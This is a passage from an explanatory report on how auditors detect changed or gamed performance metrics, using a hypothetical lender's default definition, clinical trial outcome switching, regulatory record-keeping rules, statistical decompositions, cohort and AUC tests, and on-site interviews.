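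The New England Journal replied that any interested reader could compare a trial's report with its plan. Few readers will, because the comparison took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. Two journals said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, but the average report included five outcomes that were not in the plan.

The Annals editors also complained that registry entries are often vague or out of date. Nobody can check a result against a vague plan that could mean several things. But an old entry is useful to an auditor because it shows what the researchers intended before they had any results.

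In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 research teams to the 23 published letters. One team, which had tested blood pressure drugs, said it had fixed its outcomes before anyone learned which patients had received which drug. This is a good defence against bias, because people who can't see which treatment is doing better can't choose an outcome that favours it. But the trial had conflicting sets of planned outcomes listed in different places, so readers couldn't tell which plan the team had followed.

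Another team had measured depression and anxiety at several times over two years. It objected that COMPare exaggerated the problem by treating each time as a separate outcome. The objection has some force, since this trial alone contributed 21 of the 365 undeclared outcomes. But the time of measurement can change the result, just as a lender's default rate can depend on whether it counts defaults after 90 or 180 days. The New England Journal's editors confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment when they defended one of their trials.

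### A record for a deployed model

A trial usually ends with one main report, but a deployed model produces new figures every month. Staff also see loans go bad as they happen, so unlike the blood pressure researchers, they can't claim that they changed a definition without knowing the results. A lender therefore needs to save a new version of its record for every change and note in each version which results people had already seen.

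The table shows a record for an imaginary lender that makes 30-day loans by phone, with one amendment.

| Field | Original entry, 5 January 2026 | Amendment, 20 June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | Deciding on loans to first-time borrowers | No change |
| Outcome definition | Any principal unpaid 90 days after the due date | Any principal unpaid 180 days after the due date |
| Denominator | All loans to first-time borrowers in a calendar month, including overrides and write-offs | No change |
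| Threshold | Approve scores of 600 or more | 650 or more since 12 June, because January's loans failed |
| Data cut-off | Payments up to 120 days after the end of the month | Payments up to 210 days after the end of the month |
| Code version | Model 1.0, reporting script 1.0 | Model 1.0, reporting script 1.1 |
| Pass mark | 12% or less | 9% or less |
| Action on failure | Raise the threshold by 50 points within 14 days and tell the board | No change |
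| Reason | First entry | A large local employer has started paying wages two months late |
| Results already seen | Loans from 2025 | January's loans: 15% unpaid after 90 days |
| Proposed by | Head of lending | Head of lending |
| Approved by | Board's risk committee | Board's risk committee |
| Applies to | Loans made from January | Loans made from July; both figures for January to June |

The lender had based its 12% pass mark on its 2025 loans. Of those, 12% were unpaid after 90 days and 9% after 180, because some borrowers paid late. When the lender extended the deadline to 180 days, it had to lower the pass mark to 9% to keep the test equally hard.

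In January the lender made 2,000 loans to first-time borrowers. Of these, 300 (15%) were unpaid after 90 days and 220 (11%) after 180 days. January's loans fail under both versions of the metric. They would have passed the new version if the lender had changed the outcome definition but kept the 12% pass mark.

The field for the promised action is easy to overlook. January's figure was ready on 31 May, so the lender had until 14 June to raise its threshold, and it did so on 12 June. If it had left the threshold at 600, an auditor could have seen from this field that the lender had treated a failure as acceptable without changing the metric.

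### Logs and raw outcomes

The amendments form the change log. The lender also needs an override log, which records who made each override, why, and how the loan turned out. Suppose 300 of January's 2,000 loans were unpaid after 90 days. Staff had made 200 of the 2,000 loans to people the model would have refused, and 90 of those were among the 300 unpaid. The model's own choices then had a default rate of 210/1,800, or 11.7%, which is within the original pass mark. The lender could fairly argue that the overrides, rather than the model, were at fault. Without an override log, the lender couldn't show this, and an auditor couldn't tell if someone had quietly dropped the overrides from the denominator.

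The raw outcomes are the date and amount of every payment. A lender that stores only a yes-or-no mark for "unpaid after 90 days" cannot calculate its default rate at 30 or 180 days. Lenders should also keep every applicant's original score, including the scores of people they refused, because a later version of the model might score the same applicants differently. Complete payment histories would have shown whether the borrowers behind the Hustler Fund's closed accounts had repaid.

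An auditor can rely on these records only if the lender cannot rewrite them. COMPare could look up old versions of registry entries because the registries, not the researchers, stored them. A lender can likewise give each version to an outside party on the day it takes effect. If the contents are secret, it can publish a cryptographic hash instead, which is a short code computed from the file. In practice, nobody can alter the file without changing the code.

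A hash proves that a document existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one. A lender could publish hashes for ten definitions of default and later reveal only the definition that made the lender look best. The outside party therefore has to know how many records the lender registered for each model.

### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act treats most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under the amended text, as compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the provider of such a system must test it before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider must also declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, explain why its performance metrics are appropriate, keep dated and signed test reports, and retain its technical documentation for ten years.

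These rules cover most of the original entry in the table, but they cover amendments less well. The provider has to describe relevant changes to the system, and a new definition of default arguably isn't one. The provider also has to keep the documentation up to date, but isn't expressly required to preserve every superseded version. Automatic logs must be kept for at least six months, which is too short to judge a two-year loan, although banks have to follow the record-keeping rules in financial services law.

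The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and the duties for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep an old model outside the rules by leaving its design alone, even if the lender changes how it measures the model's results.

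US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models, in April 2026. SR 11-7 had called for banks to track overrides and analyse their performance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) doesn't mention overrides. It recommends outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened, and suggests adjusting or rebuilding a model whose results stay outside the bank's thresholds, but it doesn't recommend that banks record changes to those thresholds.

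The new guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. It also states that a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for not complying. The regulators withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models at the same time, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Examination materials from before the change still contain some of the older approach. For example, the FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025) has examiners look for accuracy targets and for required actions if performance deteriorates. These correspond to the pass mark and the action on failure in the table.

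UK rules are more useful to an auditor. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, uses the term "post-model adjustment" for overrides and other changes to a model's output. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* ask banks to justify these adjustments in writing, decide in advance when to remove them, and present results with and without them. Banks should also judge a model in use against thresholds based on its development tests, which makes the thresholds harder to relax later. If a bank keeps using a model that persistently misses its targets, it has to tell senior managers.

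The PRA's *PS6/23*, which explains the final rules, calls adjustments an important risk management tool, so the PRA wasn't trying to discourage them. But the rules cover few lenders. According to the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), they are meant for firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

California's law on frontier AI covers changes to safety thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also describe any criteria that trigger updates. The developer can redact trade secrets, but it must describe what it removed, as far as the secrets allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

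The law doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so a developer could decide that a new baseline for measuring research speed is only a clarification. The 30-day disclosure period also lets a developer apply a new threshold for up to a month before the public hears of it.

### Public trackers of company policies

Outsiders can keep their own copies of anything a company publishes. A policy tracker saves a web page at intervals, compares each copy with the previous one and highlights the differences. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has run such a tracker for AI companies. In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website several voluntary safety commitments it had made with the Biden administration. The Internet Archive also saves copies of web pages, though at irregular intervals.

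A tracker's copies are good evidence because the company can't edit them, but they don't always show the exact date of a change. If a tracker saves a page on 1 May and again on 8 May, the company could have changed it on any day in between. Automatic comparison works badly for a complete rewrite, such as Anthropic's policy of February 2026, because nearly every sentence is new. A person then has to match each old commitment to its replacement, or find that there isn't one.

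### Registering AI evaluations in advance

Several recent papers argue that AI researchers should adopt registration from medicine and other sciences. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that the journals and conferences where AI researchers publish don't require registration, and recommends that these venues start requiring it. It concedes that registration can make projects longer and more stressful. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests a milder minimum, in which researchers must say whether they registered a study and, if not, why. Reviewers would also ask how many configurations the researchers tried, which would expose a team that ran ten and reported only the best.

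*Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies the idea to the benchmark itself. Its checklist covers whether the developers published a dated plan, including how they would select and exclude tasks, before they finished building the evaluation. Epoch AI dropped its chart task once models had learned to do it, and could have used such a plan to announce beforehand that it would drop any such task.

Safety tests need some extra entries. For red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes registering the types of harm, the sampling method, the lowest failure rate the test should detect, and the criteria for a decision. The failure rate matters because a small test can miss a rare problem. If a model gives harmful answers to 3% of requests, a random sample of 100 requests has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. A developer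 that has registered a plan to detect a failure rate of 0.1% can't later present 100 harmless answers as enough evidence.

The strictest proposal is *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for testing AI systems that do research. Before the test, it fixes the task, model, tools, budget, baseline, analysis and the smallest improvement that would count as useful. Every test a developer starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for false positives, even if the developer never finishes it, so the developer gains nothing by abandoning tests that go badly. If the allowance is 5% and the developer divides it equally among ten tests, a worthless system has less than a 5% chance of passing even one.

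Registration is already possible without new rules. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, publicly registered its plan and lists its departures from that plan. The paper states that the plan was time-stamped before the paper appeared online. Readers also need to know that the plan came before the analysis, because researchers normally see their results well before they publish.

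### What records miss

People can reinterpret a figure without changing anything a log would record. If a lender's staff gradually come to see 10% defaults as normal, as may have happened in Nairobi, they don't have to amend a definition or fill in a form. A written pass mark helps because it would contradict a later claim that 15% is normal. But staff can still agree among themselves that the pass mark was never realistic, and carry out the promised action so half-heartedly that it has no effect.

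A lender can also leave the recorded metric unchanged and start reporting a different one. Its default rate may still appear in an appendix while the board discusses only repayment by repeat customers. An auditor has to compare the record with the reports and presentations that managers used to notice this change.

A change log contains only the reason somebody chose to write. The entry would be the same whether the head of lending sincerely believes that late wages explain January's defaults or looked for an explanation after seeing the 15%. An auditor can check whether the employer paid late, but not whether anyone would have cared about the late wages if defaults had been low.

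Staff may also write the log long afterwards, perhaps the week before an audit. They tend to remember the good reasons and forget the changes that nobody could defend. Some signs of this are easy to check, such as a year of entries saved on the same afternoon, or a June report that uses a definition the log dates to August. But a careful person can avoid both mistakes, so if no outside party received the entries at the time of each change, the auditor has to rely on emails, meeting notes and the history of the reporting code, or test the figures directly.

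## Which calculations reveal a changed metric?

An auditor who has the date and amount of every payment can check a lender's figures without trusting its change log. The auditor first applies the old definition to the new loans.

### Recomputing the figure

Suppose a lender reports a default rate of 20% one year and 12% the next, and credits its scoring model for the drop. In both years, 28% of new borrowers and 8% of repeat borrowers were 30 days late. But repeat borrowers rose from 40% to 60% of the total, and the lender now counts a loan as in default after 90 days instead of 30. By day 90, borrowers have paid off a quarter of the loans that were 30 days late.

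| | Calculation | Default rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last year, as reported | 60% × 28% + 40% × 8% | 20% |
| This year, old definition | 40% × 28% + 60% × 8% | 16% |
| This year, as reported | 16% × ¾ | 12% |

The mix of borrowers accounts for 4 points of the fall and the definition for the other 4. That leaves nothing for the model to explain. (The model could still have improved if the applicants in each group had become riskier at the same time, but the lender's figures are no evidence of that.)

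Statisticians have a standard formula for splitting a change like this. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write it for a model's average error, and it works equally well for a default rate:

change = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Here 0 is the old period and 1 is the new one. Z is the rate for each type of person, and E averages it over the people present in a period. The first part applies the old rates to the new mix of people. The second part averages the change in rates over the new mix.

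An analyst who applied this formula to the reported figures alone would wrongly conclude that the lender's scoring had improved. Under the new definition, the rate is 21% instead of 28% for new borrowers and 6% instead of 8% for repeat borrowers. The formula attributes 4 points to the mix of borrowers and 4 to lower rates within each group. Only the payment dates show that the lower rates came from waiting longer.

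### The order of the steps

The split also depends on which change the auditor makes first. If the auditor first applies the new definition to last year's borrowers, the rate falls from 20% to 15%. Changing the mix then lowers it to 12%, so the definition accounts for 5 points of the drop and the mix for 3.

A one-point disagreement is harmless, but the order can reverse the conclusion. Suppose another lender's share of repeat borrowers also rises from 40% last year to 60% this year. Its default rate falls from 20% to 12% among new borrowers and rises from 10% to 16% among repeat borrowers. Its overall default rate falls from 16% to 14.4%.

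| | Effect of the mix | Effect of rates within groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the mix first | −2.0 points | +0.4 points |
| Change the rates first | +0.8 points | −2.4 points |

In the first row, lending got slightly worse, but a safer mix of borrowers masked the decline. In the second, lending got much better despite a riskier mix. Both rows are arithmetically correct because repeat borrowers were the safer group last year and the riskier group this year.

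Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in real data. They compared hospital deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of intensive care patients, and tried to separate differences in the patients' condition from other causes. With ordinary linear regression, the choice of reference group reversed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets. With TabPFN, a much more complex pretrained model, it did so in 76, so using a better model doesn't eliminate the problem. The reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level in only 2 of the 27 subsets and 19 of the 76.

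One common response is to average over every possible order. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. For the first lender, the average gives 3.5 points to the mix and 4.5 to the definition, which is a fair summary. For the second lender, it gives −0.6 and −1.0, so both changes appear to have helped a little, and the average hides the disagreement between the two orders. Quintero and colleagues therefore advise analysts to report the results for both orders.

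Another option is to report the overlap separately. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares the overlap to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so crediting the pleasure to either one is arbitrary. The first lender's mix alone would have lowered the rate by 4 points and its definition alone by 5, but together they lowered it by 8, so the overlap is one point.

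An auditor who only wants to know how much the new definition lowers this year's default rate can avoid the problem by applying both definitions to this year's loans. The rate is 16% under the old definition and 12% under the new one, regardless of what happened last year.

### Following cohorts

Recomputing a rate doesn't help much if the lender is growing so fast that most of its loans are too young to have failed. An auditor can correct for this by grouping loans into cohorts by when the lender made them and comparing the cohorts at the same age.

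Suppose a lender makes one-year loans with monthly payments, and counts a loan as bad if it is ever more than 90 days late. The table gives the share of each quarterly cohort that had gone bad three, six and nine months after its quarter ended, using the data available on 31 December.

| Loans made in | Number | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–March | 1,000 | 6% | 10% | 12% |
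| April–June | 2,000 | 8% | 13% | |
| July–September | 4,000 | 10% | | |
| October–December | 8,000 | | | |

So far 780 of the 15,000 loans have gone bad, so the lender can truthfully report a rate of 5.2%. Yet every cohort old enough to measure has a rate of at least 10%. The three-month column also shows that each cohort did worse than the one before it.

Refinancing can still distort the table. Suppose 200 of the 400 borrowers whose July–September loans went bad had instead taken new loans just before day 90 to pay off the old ones. The cohort's rate would be 5% instead of 10%, and 200 apparently healthy loans would appear in the latest cohort. If any of those people were first-time borrowers, the lender could call them repeat customers. To prevent this, the auditor has to treat the new loan as a continuation of the old one and count lateness from the original due date, which requires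 a record of where each repayment came from.

Write-offs are easier to deal with because they don't change the denominator, which is the number of loans the lender made. By contrast, a write-off could have cut the overdue share of the Hustler Fund's balance from 64% to 36%.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has similar rules. Under the ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), a bank fixes its list of customers at the start of a one-year period. Customers who default during the period count as defaulters even if the model no longer covers them at the end.

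Banks also have to report how many customers they exclude from the default rate. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers and 200 defaults, a rate of 2%. It excludes 500 customers because their ratings are out of date, and 50 of those defaulted. The rate among the rest is 1.6%. The bank has to report both the 500 and the 50, so a reader can add them back. But if it excludes customers because of a fault in the rating process, such as putting them in the wrong segment, the instructions require only the number of customers, so an auditor should ask how many of them defaulted.

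The main drawback of cohorts is the wait for results. In the table, more than half of the loans have no result yet. Small cohorts are also noisy. If the true default rate is 10%, a cohort of 100 loans will usually show a rate between 4% and 16%.

### Has the AUC fallen?

A default rate can stay the same while the model gets worse at ranking borrowers, so the auditor should also test the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. The ECB has banks compare the current AUC with the one from the model's development:

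S = (AUC at development − AUC now) / s

p = 1 − Φ(S)

Here, s is the standard error of the current AUC, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, as before. A small p means that a fall in AUC this large would be unlikely if the model still ranked people as well as it did at first.

To find s, the bank calculates, for each defaulter, the share of repayers whom the model ranked as safer, counting ties as half. It then divides the variance of these shares by the number of defaulters. It does the same for the repayers, using the share of defaulters ranked as riskier than each one, then adds the two results and takes the square root.

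Suppose a model had an AUC of 0.80 in development and has 0.76 now, which in Gini terms is a fall from 0.60 to 0.52. If 2% of customers default and the scores follow two bell curves of equal spread, the results are:

| Customers | Defaulters | s | S | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,250 | 25 | 0.048 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.024 | 1.68 | 0.047 |
| 20,000 | 400 | 0.012 | 3.35 | 0.0004 |

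A fall that could easily be chance at a small lender is almost certainly real at a large one. For portfolios with few defaults, the ECB lets banks combine three years of data. They first convert each year's ratings to ranks within that year, so that a general shift in the ratings doesn't distort the comparison.

The formula treats the development AUC as exact, which makes drops in AUC look more certain than they are. If the development AUC also came from a sample with 100 defaulters, the p-value in the middle row should be about 0.11 instead of 0.047. Banks have to report the variance of the development AUC, so a reader can make this correction.

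A more serious weakness is that the baseline can move. It comes from the validation behind the model's latest approval, so it resets whenever supervisors approve a material change. If that validation predates the reporting scheme, the bank may compare with the previous year instead. Suppose the AUC of a model with 100 defaulters a year falls from 0.80 to 0.785, 0.77, 0.755 and then 0.74. Each year's test against the previous year gives a p above 0.2, but testing the final AUC against the original 0.80 gives a p below 0.01. An auditor should therefore keep the first AUC and also test against it.

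Since 1 October 2026, the ECB has let banks introduce material changes to their credit risk models shortly after submitting a complete application (ECB, 2026), so baselines may soon reset more often. This makes a long series of validation results more useful. Supervisors should be able to assemble one, because the ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) require large banks to report these results for all their approved internal models.

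The AUC doesn't measure calibration, so the ECB has a separate test that compares predicted defaults with actual ones. If a model predicts that 100 of 5,000 customers (2%) will default and 125 do, the test gives a probability of about 0.7% that the true rate is 2% or less. The test assumes that customers default independently, so it will raise too many alarms in a recession, when many default together.

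### Results just past the line

The tests so far need payment records or scores. An auditor who has many results and knows the pass mark may only need to count the results near it.

The best example comes from New York's high schools, where students had to pass exams called the Regents to graduate. The important pass marks were 55 and 65 out of 100, and until 2012 teachers graded the exams of students at their own schools. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined 1,629,910 of these exams from 2004 to 2010. They found too few scores just below the pass marks and too many at or just above them.

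To measure the excess, they counted the exams at each score and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the scores near the pass marks. They used the curve to estimate how many exams would have received each omitted score under unbiased grading. They then averaged the shortfall below the pass marks and the surplus at or above them. Teachers had inflated an estimated 5.7% of all exams, or roughly 93,000, and 43.9% of those in the range where a small change could turn a fail into a pass.

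Dee and colleagues had to rule out several innocent explanations:

- Some scores are easier to get. On one biology exam, two different raw scores both converted to 77, so 1,820 students got 77 while only 915 got 76. The researchers adjusted for this.
- Students who fail can try again until they pass, which piles up scores above the line. The researchers used only first attempts.
- Schools had to re-score maths and science exams that had just failed, which could have corrected honest mistakes. But honest corrections would also have lowered some scores, and the surplus in these subjects was almost entirely at exactly 55 and 65.
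- The exams themselves might produce such a pattern. Younger pupils in the city also took tests with important pass marks, but the state graded those centrally, and their scores showed no jump.

The reforms provided even better evidence, because the manipulation fell by about 80% when the state stopped the re-scoring in 2011 and disappeared when teachers from other schools took over the grading in 2012. The calculations had helped bring about those reforms by providing the basis for a Wall Street Journal investigation, according to *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016).

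The pattern in the scores did not show why teachers inflated them. A desire to protect their schools' ratings or their own pay did not seem to explain it. The manipulation was already common before the rating systems existed, when it affected 60% of the exams in range, and it was about as frequent at schools with good ratings as at schools with bad ones. In an experiment that paid schools for better results, eligible schools inflated 41% of the exams in range and the others 44%. Dee and colleagues concluded that an important motive was probably to help students avoid the consequences of failing.

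An auditor could run a similar test on a lender that counts loans as bad at 90 days overdue. Suppose about 20 overdue loans a day leave the lender's books between days 70 and 84, but the rate rises to 60 a day between days 85 and 89. Over those five days, about 200 more loans leave than at the earlier rate. Some of the increase may be legitimate, because debt collectors have a reason to call most often just before the deadline. Payment records would show how many of the 200 borrowers paid in cash and how many got a new loan.

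The test doesn't work for a lender that publishes one default rate a year, because a single figure has no distribution. It also misses inflation that affects all scores equally, and it can't detect a change in the pass mark unless the auditor knows the old one.

### Trying every reasonable definition

An auditor who does not know the old definition can still compute the metric under every definition a reasonable person might have chosen, and see where the reported figure falls among the results.

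Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed this method for social science in *Specification Curve*. The researcher lists every reasonable way to analyse the data, runs them all, plots the results in order, and then tests whether the results as a whole could be due to chance. They tried it on a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 reasonable analyses, only 37 supported the claim with statistical significance. If names made no difference, about 43 would be expected to do so by chance.

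The table applies the idea to the first lender in this section, assuming that repeat borrowers' loans are twice as large as new borrowers'. Asterisks mark the figures the lender reported.

| Definition | Last year | This year | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New borrowers, 30 days late | 28% | 28% | 0 |
| New borrowers, 90 days late | 21% | 21% | 0 |
| All borrowers, 30 days late | 20%* | 16% | 4 points |
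| All money lent, 30 days late | 16.6% | 13% | 3.6 points |
| All borrowers, 90 days late | 15% | 12%* | 3 points |
| All money lent, 90 days late | 12.4% | 9.8% | 2.7 points |

This year's reported figure is the second lowest of six, which proves little, since a definition chosen at random would be among the lowest two a third of the time. The last column is more informative because no single definition gives a fall of more than 4 points, yet the lender reported a fall of 8. An auditor could conclude from this that the definition had changed, without knowing which one the lender used in either year.

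The same model can score very differently depending on how it is evaluated. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained 61,440 models to predict who has public health insurance in the US, and evaluated each one in 28 ways. They measured how unequally a model treated racial groups, on a scale from 0 (equally) to 1. For 94.5% of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9 across evaluations. One fairly typical model scored 0.64 under the standard evaluation and 0 under another.

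But not all 28 were reasonable. Some left out the smallest racial groups, a practice Simson and colleagues strongly discourage. Tiny groups probably also explain some of the extreme scores, because a group of three people can easily have an error rate of 0% or 100% by chance.

AI benchmarks have the same problem. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 language models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 common set-ups. One model, gemma4-31b, scored anywhere from 31% to 89%. Scores depended most on whether the software read the answer from the model's text or picked the option to which the model gave the highest probability. Under the standard set-up, gemma4-31b scored 88%, and most other models also scored near their maximum. A developer who followed normal practice and reported only the standard score would still be showing the model at nearly its best.

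Parupudi also found that four different models could rank first, depending on the set-up, but two of them led in 24 of the 26 set-ups, usually by about 100 questions or more. The other two led once each, by one question and by three. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, had milder results. Changing the wording of the instructions typically moved a model's overall score by only 14% of the gap between the best and worst models, although some models moved up or down by as many as seven places.

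The method's weak point is its list of definitions. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that experts will disagree about what belongs on it. A lender could also pad the list with lenient definitions, such as 180 and 360 days late, until its own choice looked moderate. This is harder if the auditor draws up the list before seeing the results.

### Applicants the lender refused

All these calculations use only people who got a loan. Nobody knows whether the others would have repaid, which limits what an auditor can recompute after a lender changes its cut-off.

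Suppose a lender approved everyone who scored 600 or more last year. It made 1,000 loans, and 150 defaulted. This year it raised the cut-off to 650 and made 700 loans, and 63 defaulted. The default rate fell from 15% to 9%. The auditor can apply the new cut-off to last year's loans by leaving out the 300 borrowers who scored below 650, of whom 90 defaulted. The remaining 700 had 60 defaults, or 8.6%, so the default rate didn't fall when the same cut-off is applied to both years.

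The auditor can't do the reverse calculation and find this year's default rate at the old cut-off, because no applicants who scored between 600 and 649 got a loan this year. If there were 300 of them, the rate could be anything from 6.3% (63 of 1,000) to 36.3% (363 of 1,000). The auditor could assume that 30% of them would have defaulted, as last year, but then the calculation can't detect any change in that group.

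The higher cut-off also lowers the AUC among approved borrowers, even if the model is as good as before, so the auditor should compare borrowers in the same range of scores in both years. The ECB's test has this limitation too, because it covers a bank's existing customers but not the applicants the bank rejected.

A lender can estimate the default rate among applicants below the cut-off by approving a few of them at random. If it lends to 100 of them and 30 default, the true rate is probably between 21% and 39%. That range is wide, but much narrower than the 0% to 100% range the lender would have without these loans. With loans of 500 shillings, the experiment would put at most 50,000 shillings (about US$400) at risk.

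### False alarms

A repeated measurement rarely gives exactly the same result, even when nobody has changed anything. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured this variation for a benchmark in which one AI model judges the answers of two others. Yorke ran the test three times with the same 500 questions, answers, judge and judging instructions. The overall score moved by about one point, which was enough to place the model under test 11th, 7th and 11th on a leaderboard of 28. On average, 21% of the individual verdicts changed between runs.

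An auditor who doesn't know this could mistake ordinary noise for a new grading rule. Looking only at the total score could also lead an auditor to miss a real change in the rules. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 27% of the verdicts differed from those under the original instructions, but the overall score moved by only half a point. An auditor should therefore compare individual cases as well as totals, and run the unchanged test at least twice to see how much the results vary.

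False alarms also increase with the number of tests. If the Nairobi bank with at least 25 models tested 25 of them each month at the 5% level, it would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in any given month and would get about 15 false alarms a year.

The auditor can't just test less, because averages hide problems in small groups. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) makes this point about hospitals, where clinicians often check a model's average performance by hand and only occasionally. An overall fall in accuracy from 85% to 83% looks minor, but it could reflect a 20-point fall for a tenth of the patients. As a compromise, Singh and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand how large a group and how large a fall must be to count. Otherwise staff get so many trivial alarms that they stop responding.

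An alarm may correctly detect a change in the data even when performance has not changed. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) concerns an AI model that looks for tumours in tissue images. A new scanner or a different stain can change the images enough to trigger an alarm without affecting the diagnoses.

The cause may also be in the records. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a shift in the data can come from a change in the population or a fault in data collection, and that the shift alone doesn't reveal which. Suppose a lender's overall default rate stays at 20%, but repeat borrowers grow from 40% to 60% of all borrowers and their default rate rises from 8% to 14.7%. The lender may have expanded its repeat lending carelessly, or a software update may have mislabelled a third of the new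 borrowers as repeat borrowers, which would produce the same figures. To find out, the auditor has to check the original loan applications or talk to whoever maintains the software.

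## What can auditors learn only on site, and who lets them in?

An auditor can learn from payment records and change logs that a lender changed its definition of default. But the auditor usually has to talk to staff and watch them work to learn who objected, why the others overruled them, and whether managers look at the default rate at all.

The imaginary lender extended its repayment deadline from 90 days to 180 after 15% of January's loans went unpaid, against a limit of 12%. An auditor would want to know whether anyone at the lender believed the reason recorded in its change log, which was that a large local employer had started paying wages two months late.

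### Several accounts of one figure

To find out, the auditor can pick one figure, here the 15%, and interview several people about it separately. The interviewees should include someone who calculated the figure, someone who had to act on it, and someone who deals with customers. A former employee is also useful because they have less to lose by being frank, although they may hold a grudge.

Auditors have to interview people separately because junior staff may not want to contradict their manager. It also helps to start with open questions, such as how the person learned that January had gone badly and what they thought would happen next. An auditor who begins by asking why the lender changed its definition will probably hear the reason already recorded in the log. Later questions can be more pointed, such as "Who disagreed?" and "What result would have made you stop lending?"

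Suppose the head of lending says that an employer's late wages caused the problem and that everyone agreed. The data scientist remembers objecting that nobody had checked. A debt collector says that few of the people who hadn't paid worked for that employer. The lender's database doesn't record where borrowers work, but the collectors' call notes do, and they show that only 40 of the 300 worked there. Even if all 40 had paid on time, 260 of the 2,000 loans (13%) would have been unpaid, and January would still have failed.

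The auditor could have made this calculation without interviewing anyone, but wouldn't have known to look in the call notes.

The collector also mentions that in the autumn of 2025 the same employer paid late. Defaults were on target then, and nobody suggested a longer deadline. This is some evidence that the lender wouldn't have changed the definition if January's result had been good, though the earlier delay may have been too short to matter.

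### Following a bad result through the company

People's memories of what they expected tend to shift once they know what happened. The Nairobi interviews had this weakness, and so would these. The auditor therefore has to compare each account with minutes, messages, slides and saved dashboards from the time. Putting those documents in order shows how the company's description of the result changed between its discovery and the decision:

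| Date | Document | Description of January's loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 May | Data scientist's message to the head of lending | 15% unpaid, over the 12% limit |
| 3 June | Slides for the product team | 15% unpaid, perhaps partly because of late wages |
| 10 June | Minutes of the lending meeting | 15% unpaid because of late wages |
| 18 June | Paper for the board's risk committee | 15% unpaid because of late wages, "otherwise in line with expectations" |

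The figure is the same in all four documents, but late wages went from a possible cause to the whole explanation, and only the first message mentions the 12% limit. The auditor can now ask the people who attended the meeting on 10 June whether anyone mentioned the limit.

The auditor should choose which result to trace, because the lender would probably offer one it had handled well. The auditor should also trace a good result, to see whether staff questioned it as closely as the bad one.

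### Watching a review meeting

An observer in a meeting can record which figures are on the screen, how long people discuss each one, and whether anybody mentions the pass mark. At DeepNetwork, Passi noticed that performance figures came up once in an hour-long presentation, a detail that meeting minutes would probably leave out.

Managers may also say they follow one measure while using another. Dashboard software often records who opened which page. If managers opened the page on repeat customers 60 times last month and the page on first-time borrowers twice, the second page probably has little influence on their decisions, whatever the official metric is. Bonus rules can also help show which measure managers use.

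Observing one meeting gives only weak evidence of how staff treat bad results. If staff explain away a bad result in a quarter of their meetings, an observer has a 25% chance of seeing it in one meeting and a 58% chance of seeing it at least once in three.

Staff may also perform for the observer by asking tougher questions than usual or postponing an awkward topic. The auditor can attend several meetings, choose them at short notice, and compare them with the minutes of unobserved meetings. If the pass mark comes up in every observed meeting but in none of the previous year's minutes, the staff were probably performing, though the auditor has still learned that they know they should be discussing it.

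### Cost and confidentiality

On-site auditing is slow. Suppose two auditors need 20 working days each to interview ten people, attend three meetings and trace two results. At $500 a day per auditor, that costs $20,000. A large bank could easily afford this, but a small lender might struggle to. A regulator could use a shorter audit for small companies, with three interviews and one trace, and do the full audit only when their figures look odd.

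Confidentiality is harder to protect in a small company. At a startup like Moonshot, managers could easily guess who "a data scientist" was in an auditor's report. The auditor can avoid this by using interviews to find documents and then citing only the documents. In the example, the report could quote the call notes and the minutes without mentioning the collector or the data scientist. But if somebody objected only out loud, the auditor has to leave the objection out or get that person's permission to include it.

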